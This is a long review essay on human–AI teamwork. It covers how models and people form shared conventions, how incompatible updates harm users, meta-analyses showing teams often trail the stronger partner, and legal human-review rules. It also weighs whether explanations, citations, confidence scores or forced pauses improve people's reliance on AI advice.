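Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker model to form conventions without using examples of people forming them. The model wrote four descriptions of each image, and a second model guessed which image each one meant. Training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or failed. Over a game with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to one trained for success alone.

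Training had to target both success and brevity. Training for success alone made messages grow 7% longer over a game, while training for brevity alone left a simulated listener guessing at close to chance. Long descriptions take people time and effort, but a model has no reason to be brief unless its training or instructions give it one.

### When people and models take turns

In the games of Vaduguru and colleagues, the model gave all the descriptions, so no human listener could have proposed "the heron". In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns. Each pair went through ten tangrams five times, describing them to each other and learning after each choice whether it was right. The pairs were two people, two copies of GPT-5, or one of each.

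| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, fifth round | Words, first round | Words, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | – | about 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies developed reliable but very wordy conventions. Mixed pairs did much worse than human pairs or GPT-5 pairs, so the problem wasn't simply that people or the model couldn't do the task. People mostly compared a figure to something familiar, such as a skater, while the model tended to list the triangles and squares in it. When a person proposed a short name, the model often didn't adopt it. The model was also no more likely to reuse its description after a human partner understood it than after the partner guessed wrong.

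In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its descriptions. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs, but they were still less accurate and reused fewer words. Short messages help only if both partners interpret the figure the same way.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, let partners converse freely, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had. The pairs matched pictures of baskets over four rounds, and only pairs of people became significantly more accurate. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was the matcher, accuracy began at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order and kept adding new details. Some people asked it to clarify, without success, and stopped asking. The researchers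 had turned off the model's extended reasoning to keep it responsive, so the result may understate what it could do with more time.

The accuracy of two copies of GPT-5.2 also fell in this study, from 92% to 77%, whereas the copies of GPT-5 had improved to 99% with tangrams. Zeng, Paige and colleagues ran 40 more basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 to find out why the studies disagreed (*Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, 2026). Both models stayed wordy when given a general instruction to be informative but concise. When emphatically instructed to shorten and reuse descriptions, GPT-5.5 cut its basket descriptions from 59 words per round to 33 and was still 97.5% accurate at the end.

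The researchers conclude that the wording of the prompt explains the disagreement about length, although their two prompts differed in other ways as well. Accuracy was high under both prompts, so something else must explain the earlier decline. Memory is a plausible explanation, because the models in the new games could see pictures from previous rounds, unlike those in the first basket study.

GPT-5.5 shortened its descriptions because its instructions required it, whereas people shorten theirs when their partner shows that they have understood. Someone who watched only the last round might miss this difference and think that the model had formed conventions as people do. The same instruction could do harm with a partner who hadn't understood.

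In human–AI pairs, the person may do most of the adapting. Zeng and colleagues summarise a study by Poelitz and colleagues in which people working on a puzzle with GPT-4.1 were more likely to adopt its expressions than it was to adopt theirs. A shared vocabulary can therefore be a form of deference, though it is usually harmless if the words are clear.

### Learning where a system fails

A user can also adapt to a system that never adapts in return, by forming a mental model of where it fails. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In their experiments, people learned a boundary more easily when it involved few conditions and the system failed every time those conditions held. For example, it would be much easier to learn that a system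 is always wrong about patients with metal implants than that it is wrong about half of the patients over 60 who have implants and came in at night.

A belief about where a system fails can be false, unlike a name for a tangram, and an update to the system can make a true belief false. Bansal and colleagues let people learn where an AI made errors and then replaced it with a more accurate version. For some participants the pattern of errors stayed the same, for others it changed in a compatible way, and for a third group the new version made errors on cases that the old one had got right. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible updates lowered it even though the AI had become more accurate.

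They measure this property with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 80 right, and its 20 errors are all on patients with metal implants. A radiologist who has learned this accepts the system's answer for everyone else and reads the 20 implant scans herself, getting 18 right. Together they get 98 right. The developer can choose between two updates that each get 90 scans right. Update A fixes half of the implant errors and changes nothing else. Update B fixes all of them but introduces 10 errors on other patients.

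| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI gets right | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Compatibility with the old version | – | 80/80 (100%) | 70/80 (87.5%) |
| Right among the 80 she accepts | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Right among the 20 she reads herself | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Team total before she notices the change | 98 | 98 | 88 |
| Team total after she learns the new pattern | 98 | 99 | 99 |

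Update B makes the AI more accurate but the team worse. The team even does worse than the AI alone, because the radiologist spends her effort on scans that no longer need it. If she learns the new pattern and is equally accurate on those scans, both updates lead to the same total. The harm from incompatibility therefore lasts only until she discovers the new errors, but this could be slow because prompt feedback on scans may be scarce.

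A radiologist who accepted every answer would go from 80 correct answers to 90 with either update. Update B harms only users who have paid attention to the system's mistakes. Developers won't see this harm if they test updates on people who never used the old version.

The compatibility score has to be read alongside accuracy, since an update that changes nothing scores 100%. It also counts all new errors equally, however serious. Bansal and colleagues proposed a retraining method that lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility, and tested it by simulating updates in three high-stakes fields. If developers know which cases have changed, warning users about them might provide some of the same benefit without reducing accuracy.

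### From games to work

Little office work resembles a reference game, in which partners see the same few objects repeatedly, each description has one right answer, and the partners usually learn soon whether they have understood each other. The test closest to office work in this research is a second task by Hua and colleagues, in which models completed an assistant's replies to questions about subjects such as social security and motor vehicles. One trained model referred back to an earlier topic more concisely than its untrained version in 135 of 481 cases, and less concisely in 46. But an AI judge compared only how concise the wording was, so the test doesn't show that anyone understood the answers better.

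Partners don't always need brevity. In the first basket study, Zeng and colleagues point out that people put in as much effort as their purpose requires, and that air traffic control may require perfect accuracy. Private shorthand can also confuse a third person who has to use it. If a nurse and an AI system come to call a treatment "the usual" in their notes, the nurse on the next shift may not know which treatment they mean.

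*What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two years of developing an AI assistant for factory workers. The workers often blocked its camera because they didn't know what it needed to see, so the team marked the area on the workbench with tape. One worker learned that phrases such as "right now" helped the system match his speech to the video, and asked for a list of phrases he could use on purpose. These are anecdotes from Intel researchers about their own project, but they show conventions forming at work. They also show that people did much of the adapting, since the workers had to change what they did and the developers had to explain why.

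Bansal and colleagues' result probably carries over better than the scores from reference games. It requires only that users have learned where a system fails and that an update changes where it fails. The first condition may be uncommon with chatbots, because their mistakes seldom follow a rule as simple as the one about metal implants. But users who have learned such a rule have reason to check whether it still holds with each new version of the model.

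## The view that work should go to the better partner

On this view, people and AI systems should usually divide the work, with each task going to whichever partner does it better. When both judge the same case and a person combines the two answers, the result is often worse than the stronger partner would have managed alone. The radiologist who read the scans of patients with metal implants herself and left the rest to her software divided the work this way, so she didn't have to weigh its answer against her own on every scan. The trial by Goh and colleagues, in which a chatbot outscored the physicians who could consult it, shows why the idea is attractive.

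Over-reliance and under-reliance can both make a team perform worse than its better member. Delegating the work to one partner avoids both problems because there is no disagreement to settle. But someone has to know in advance which partner is better, and nobody checks the result.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed, with enough detail to work out how much the scores varied. Of 5,126 papers, 74 contained qualifying experiments. There were 106 of these experiments, which provided 370 comparisons.

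To put such different tasks on one scale, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g, which also includes a small correction for sample size:

g = (team's average score − better partner's average score) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive value means complementarity. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so a typical team scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below its better member. Teams did considerably better than people working alone (g = 0.64). AI help usually improved people's work, but giving the whole task to the better partner would have improved it more.

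The average hides large differences between kinds of task and kinds of team:

| Comparisons | g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

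The last two rows complicate the view, because adding a person to a stronger AI made performance worse, while adding an AI to a stronger person improved it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

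So the evidence favours handing a task to the AI when the AI is better at it, but it doesn't favour refusing the AI's advice when the person is better. The result for open-ended work is less certain. It comes from only 34 comparisons, and although it differs significantly from the result for fixed choices, the average gain could be zero.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each partner in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against having the AI advise and the person decide, but it offers little support for any particular replacement.

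The standard of comparison is also a little harsh on teams. Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better partner from the scores after the experiment, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand and will sometimes choose wrongly. When two partners are about equally good, the one with the higher score may just have been lucky.

### Why a strong AI is hard to improve on

If the person and the AI agree, the final answer is usually the one they share. The team can then do better or worse than the AI only where the person overrides it, which gives a simple rule:

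team's score − AI's score = overrides that were right − overrides that were wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) that when the AI is the more accurate partner, a team of this kind is more accurate than either partner alone if and only if its right overrides outnumber its wrong ones.

In the earlier 100-case example, the person overrode the AI correctly 6 times and wrongly 5 times, so the team narrowly beat the AI. Now suppose a new version of the AI gets 95 right instead of 80, while the person still gets 70 right alone and responds to the AI as before.

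| First answers | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | Nothing to resolve | 68 |
| Only the person right | 2 | Yields to the AI 40% of the time | 1.2 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | Accepts the correction 75% of the time | 20.25 |
| Neither right | 3 | Both give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 89.45 |

The team now scores about 89, six points below the AI alone. The person reviews as well as before, with both reliance rates unchanged, but an override would now help in only 2 cases and hurt in 27. To match the AI while resisting 60% of its errors, the person would have to accept about 96% of its good corrections. Even perfect judgment would raise the team's score only to 97.

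People may adjust their habits as a system improves, especially if they get feedback. The example shows what happens if they don't. A user may see no problem, because they would have scored 70 alone and now score 89.

Campagner and colleagues applied their rule to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three of the studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and wrong overrides outnumbered right ones. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

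The counts in these studies suggest instead that clinicians overrode the AI often enough, but too often in the wrong cases. In a study of knee scans, radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI 80%, and the two together 77%. The radiologists rejected the AI's answer correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. When only the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer 84% of the time. When only they were right, they switched to the AI's wrong answer 9% of the time. In the other three unsuccessful studies, clinicians kept between 59% and 66% of the wrong answers that the AI could have corrected and gave up about 15% of the right answers that it contradicted.

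The largest gain came in a study of spinal X-rays. Orthopaedists alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, but together they reached 88%. Because they were about equally accurate and often wrong on different images, combining their judgments could help a lot, and the orthopaedists settled 83 of the 97 disagreements correctly. The study covered only 12 X-rays, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

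### Dividing the work case by case

A hospital can split its scans between the partners, which is easy when the software's errors follow a known rule, as they did with the implant patients.

Where no simple rule exists, researchers have tried to train AI systems to decide which cases to pass to a person, an approach called learning to defer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe one system that accounts for both its own accuracy and the person's, and a method for sorting medical cases that beat both the human and the machine. Overall accuracy isn't enough to divide cases well. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a fixed rule for combining answers can't generally beat both partners if it uses only their average accuracy. They also cite a result that finding a division of cases that achieves complementarity is generally computationally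 infeasible. In practice, that leaves approximate methods, which may still be good enough for a particular clinic.

Assigning each case to the better partner requires data on the person's mistakes as well as the machine's. A system that measures only its own uncertainty may pass a case to someone who is even less likely to get it right.

### Newer studies

The studies in the 2024 meta-analysis predate most research on chatbots. There was some reason to expect better results from newer systems, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

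Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 comparisons, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The comparison with the better partner comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers still don't measure how the AI does by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the loss to −0.20. AI agents also searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, but no independent group has checked the work. The new estimate makes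 it less likely that the loss was peculiar to older AI, but it doesn't show that the loss has grown.

There was also some support for dividing the work. Teams did better relative to the better partner working alone when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031). The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

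Some recent teams do beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with an LLM's recommendations scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people without the LLM, and the LLM without people. Both alternatives also had recommendations from conventional planning software. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part (p = 0.0001), but the researchers averaged it over only three scenarios, and results might differ in others.

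### The trivia tournaments

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied delegation and advice in the same people. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose teammates from 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

In the advice rounds, the players agreed on a first answer, saw answers from two AI agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

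| Answer | Right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Either agent, if someone always knew which to believe | 77.6% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than the players or their agents alone, and even better than a person with a perfect sense of which agent to believe. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. The paper also reports that players adopted 94.4% of correct AI answers, which implies that they missed 5.6%, so the two figures must count opportunities differently. By either figure, the players were much better at judging when to accept an AI answer than the participants in most laboratory studies.

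Over the tournaments, players also got better at picking the right agent when the agents disagreed, going from 27.1% of the time to 75.0%. This improvement is hard to explain if they were simply deferring whenever they were stuck.

Other teams may not do as well, though, for several reasons. The question writers had tried to make the strengths of people and AI complement each other, so there was more to gain from teamwork than in ordinary work. In about half of the cases, the players had no first answer or weren't confident in it. They adopted an AI answer in 96.3% of those cases, when taking advice carried little risk. The comparison with the AI is also less demanding than it seems. The agents' accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%, so a team that always had access to the strongest agent might have done almost as well by copying it.

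Players did worst when one agent agreed with their wrong answer and the other agent was right, missing the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. That may be part of it, but two of the three answers matched, and agreement is usually a sign that an answer is right. Someone with no stake in the first answer might have made the same choice. These cases must have been uncommon, since their overall miss rate was much lower.

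For delegation, teams answered a different kind of question, which a moderator read aloud, starting with the hardest clues. Any player or AI agent could interrupt with an answer. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer lost five points and its chance at the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the match, but they had to decide before hearing what it would say. In one match, after a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent.

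Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Together, the teams got 79% of the points that they could have gained by muting with perfect foresight. But they rarely chose the best moment. They muted at the ideal time in 9% of cases, too late in 73% and too early in 18%. When they acted too early, they did so by an average of 9.8 questions, which threw away a lot of useful answers. (The paper also states that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early. The other figures rule this out, because early mutings in 18% of cases would move the average by less than two questions, and the late ones would pull it back.)

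Real teams can't know which later questions an agent will get wrong, so they are unlikely to find the ideal moment often. The gains suggest that people can delegate fairly well after watching an agent for a while, even if they are slow to act on what they saw. The researchers had to estimate these gains because nobody knows whether a player would have answered correctly if an agent had stayed silent.

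### Human review as a legal safeguard

If the aim is accuracy alone, a person whose review makes a strong AI's decisions less accurate should stop reviewing them. Many laws require the review anyway. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to disregard or reverse the output. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The rule doesn't apply yet, because an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

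Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to resist it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes a broader version of this criticism. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents, including the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition for some important decisions if a person reviews the results. Green argues that most research finds that people cannot do the oversight these rules require.

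He then argues that the rules can do harm. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can point to the human reviewer as a reason to go ahead. If the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who is often a junior employee. The public gets a sense of security that the review doesn't justify.

Green proposes conditions for governments' use of algorithms, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification. The agency would bear the burden of proof, although somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

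Average accuracy doesn't capture every reason to keep a person involved. Some errors are much worse than others, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with the 95% accurate AI, the person corrects 1.2 of its errors and introduces 6.75 new ones. Review would still be worthwhile if the errors it caught were more than about 5.6 times as harmful as the errors it added. People may also want a judge or welfare officer to respond to their circumstances, which a risk score leaves out. A person can be better than the AI at this part of the decision even when the AI predicts more accurately.

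### When reviewers caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which human review worked, at least in part. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Starting in August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, the system labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

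The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores. The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers sent 66% of all calls with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They accepted most of the wrong labels, then, but were more sceptical of them. (A call without a proper mandatory label could still deserve an investigation.)

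The hotline workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others. The social workers' decisions support the hotline workers' judgment without relying on the recalculated score being correct.

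Unlike Beebe, the nurse who followed a sepsis alert that she doubted, the hotline workers declined about a third of the mandatory investigations, even though they needed approval to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers could do this because they had heard the call, could still look up the correct information in the family's records, and had learned to make these decisions before the algorithm arrived. The researchers studied past records rather than running an experiment, so they can't tell how much each factor mattered, or whether workers hired later would do as well.

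Someone who sees only a score has little basis for rejecting it. The hotline workers could correct the algorithm because they had evidence that it lacked. Their case therefore differs from that of a radiologist and an AI system reading the same image, and it suggests that a law on human review should address what reviewers can see, as well as whether they have the power to overrule the system.

### When there is too much to review

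Reviewers also need time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before adding them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

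Output per developer had doubled after ten months. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. Human reviewers looked at 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review covered 84%, up from 19%.

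The percentages make it look as if people reviewed less than before. Combining them with the growth in volume gives a different picture. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the later figures are roughly these:

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

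People reviewed more code in total and commented on more of it, but the amount that no person looked at grew about ninefold. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which reviewers did so.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly dropped. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These rough measures miss security flaws, outages and hard-to-maintain code, and the researchers say they can't rule out such problems. If the code is as good as before, much of the old human review may have been unnecessary, which would support handing that review to AI.

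But the company handed over review because there was too much code, without first establishing that the software was the better reviewer. The researchers note that evaluation of automated reviewers has only just begun. Using AI for review also doesn't seem to make the workload manageable. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code still struggled with the volume, although some had adopted it because they couldn't keep up.

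## Whether interface design and training can correct reliance

Reviewers with plenty of time still accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and researchers disagree about why. Some blame the interface, arguing that an answer alone gives users nothing to judge it by, so a better display should help. Others blame human attention and expect people to skim any display. A third group blames the AI's errors. If a system's mistakes look like its correct answers, no display can help users tell them apart.

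A good remedy should improve discrimination, meaning people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Overall accuracy is a poor test of this because it can also rise when people accept more advice of every kind.

### Explanations

Explanations are supposed to make users doubt an AI's answer when the reason given for it is bad. By 2020 several experiments seemed to confirm this, since people did better with explained advice than alone. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in every study they compared, the AI would have done better still by itself. The explanations might only have persuaded people to copy an AI that performed better than they did.

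To rule this out, the study used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

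On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw the words the AI based its answer on got 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided. Even so, 70% of participants on the beer reviews found the AI's help useful when an expert had written the explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

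Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and also found that explanations often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps marking the areas the AI based its verdict on. The heatmaps helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they encouraged radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there. Offering several types of explanation didn't help people spot errors either. Because the review selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, it is better evidence on whether explanations stop people accepting bad advice than on whether they help people accept good advice.

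Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI when they make its answers easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who picked the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a highlight of the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

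Highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy in the largest maze also rose. Solving a maze that size takes much more effort than following a coloured line and checking whether it crosses a wall. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), checking became harder and the benefit shrank. Paying more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. These results suggest that people read explanations at least sometimes.

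But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because people can verify the highlighted route without knowing how the AI works. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. A highlighted word in a beer review doesn't show whether the AI's answer is right, because a reader can agree that "refreshing" is a positive word and still not know whether the reviewer liked the beer.

### Citations

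When an AI's answer cites a source, a doctor can read the source to see whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers with sources from an LLM-based assistant called CORA. They judged whether each source supported the answer before giving a final answer of their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% for the initial answers to 82.6% for the final ones.

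The physicians responded strongly to sources that seemed to support CORA's answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted CORA's answer when only CORA was right | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when the sources appeared to support it. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers didn't assign support at random. They told physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

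The physicians also treated the absence of support as a stronger warning than it was. Even without support, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. In total, the physicians settled 141 of 219 disagreements correctly, and they would have settled 171 correctly by always accepting CORA's answer. CORA's overall accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts, was about 87.5%, so this is another team that did better than the person alone but not better than the AI alone.

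### Confidence displays

Many designers prefer to show a number for how likely the AI is to be right. This number can be accurate on average without helping users decide which answers to reject. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and displays "80% confident" every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which 20 answers are wrong. They need a score that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

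Researchers measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For LLMs answering realistic factual questions, values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). That is well above chance, but the scores of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of its correct ones.

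Even a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a score will help a team, because the score has to separate right from wrong answers in the cases where the person and the AI disagree. In the earlier set of 100 cases, the person alone would get 70 right and the AI 80. The table compares two hypothetical scores that mark each of the AI's answers as high or low confidence.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
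| Marked high when both are right (60 cases) | 60 | 30 |
| Marked high when only the person is right (10 cases) | 0 | 2 |
| Marked high when only the AI is right (20 cases) | 0 | 16 |
| Marked high when neither is right (10 cases) | 0 | 5 |
| AUC over all 100 cases | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Team total if the person accepts high and rejects low | 70 | 84 |

Score A looks much better by the usual measure. But it marks every disagreement low, so someone who follows it rejects all the AI's corrections and scores 70, exactly what they would have scored alone. Score B has a mediocre AUC and lifts the team above both partners. A real score will resemble A if people and the AI find the same cases hard. (Score A would still be handy for deciding which cases need a second human opinion, since all 20 of the AI's errors are marked low.)

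In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 7 of the AI's 8 errors in each set of 50 reviews fell among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence. The AI was right on the other 18, so a person who set aside all 25 answers would have needed to get more than 72% of those reviews right to do better. Doubting an answer helps only if the person then finds a better one. The researchers tried an "adaptive" display, which highlighted evidence for both possible answers when confidence was low and only for the AI's answer when it was high. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but the team's accuracy didn't significantly improve.

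### What people infer from wording

Chatbots usually don't display a confidence score, so users have to guess from the text how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how far such guesses differ from the models' internal confidence. They calculated that confidence for three models from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, then showed people the models' ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

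The internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, and they generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. These models are now old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected people's confidence. People also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. A designer who asks for fuller explanations could therefore lead people to accept more answers without giving them any more useful information.

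The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Changing a few words in this way made people's judgments of the answers better calibrated and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

It didn't lead to better decisions, however. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The questions covered specialist subjects that most of them hadn't studied, so even someone who correctly sensed that an answer was unreliable had little basis for choosing another, whereas a doctor who gets the same warning can order a test.

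### Making people think first

Another approach is to leave the AI's output alone and change what people do before they use it. Checklists and compulsory pauses do this in medicine and aviation, and psychologists call them cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked a button. Another required people to answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them revise their answer. The third made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

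The workers looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In some cases, a warning also showed how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain, but this made no significant difference.

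The researchers analysed the three forcing designs as a group and found no significant differences between them in later comparisons. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right across all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

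Forcing substantially reduced over-reliance, although when the AI was wrong, people still did worse than those who had no AI. Because accuracy improved in these cases but hardly changed overall, it must have fallen slightly when the AI was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%.

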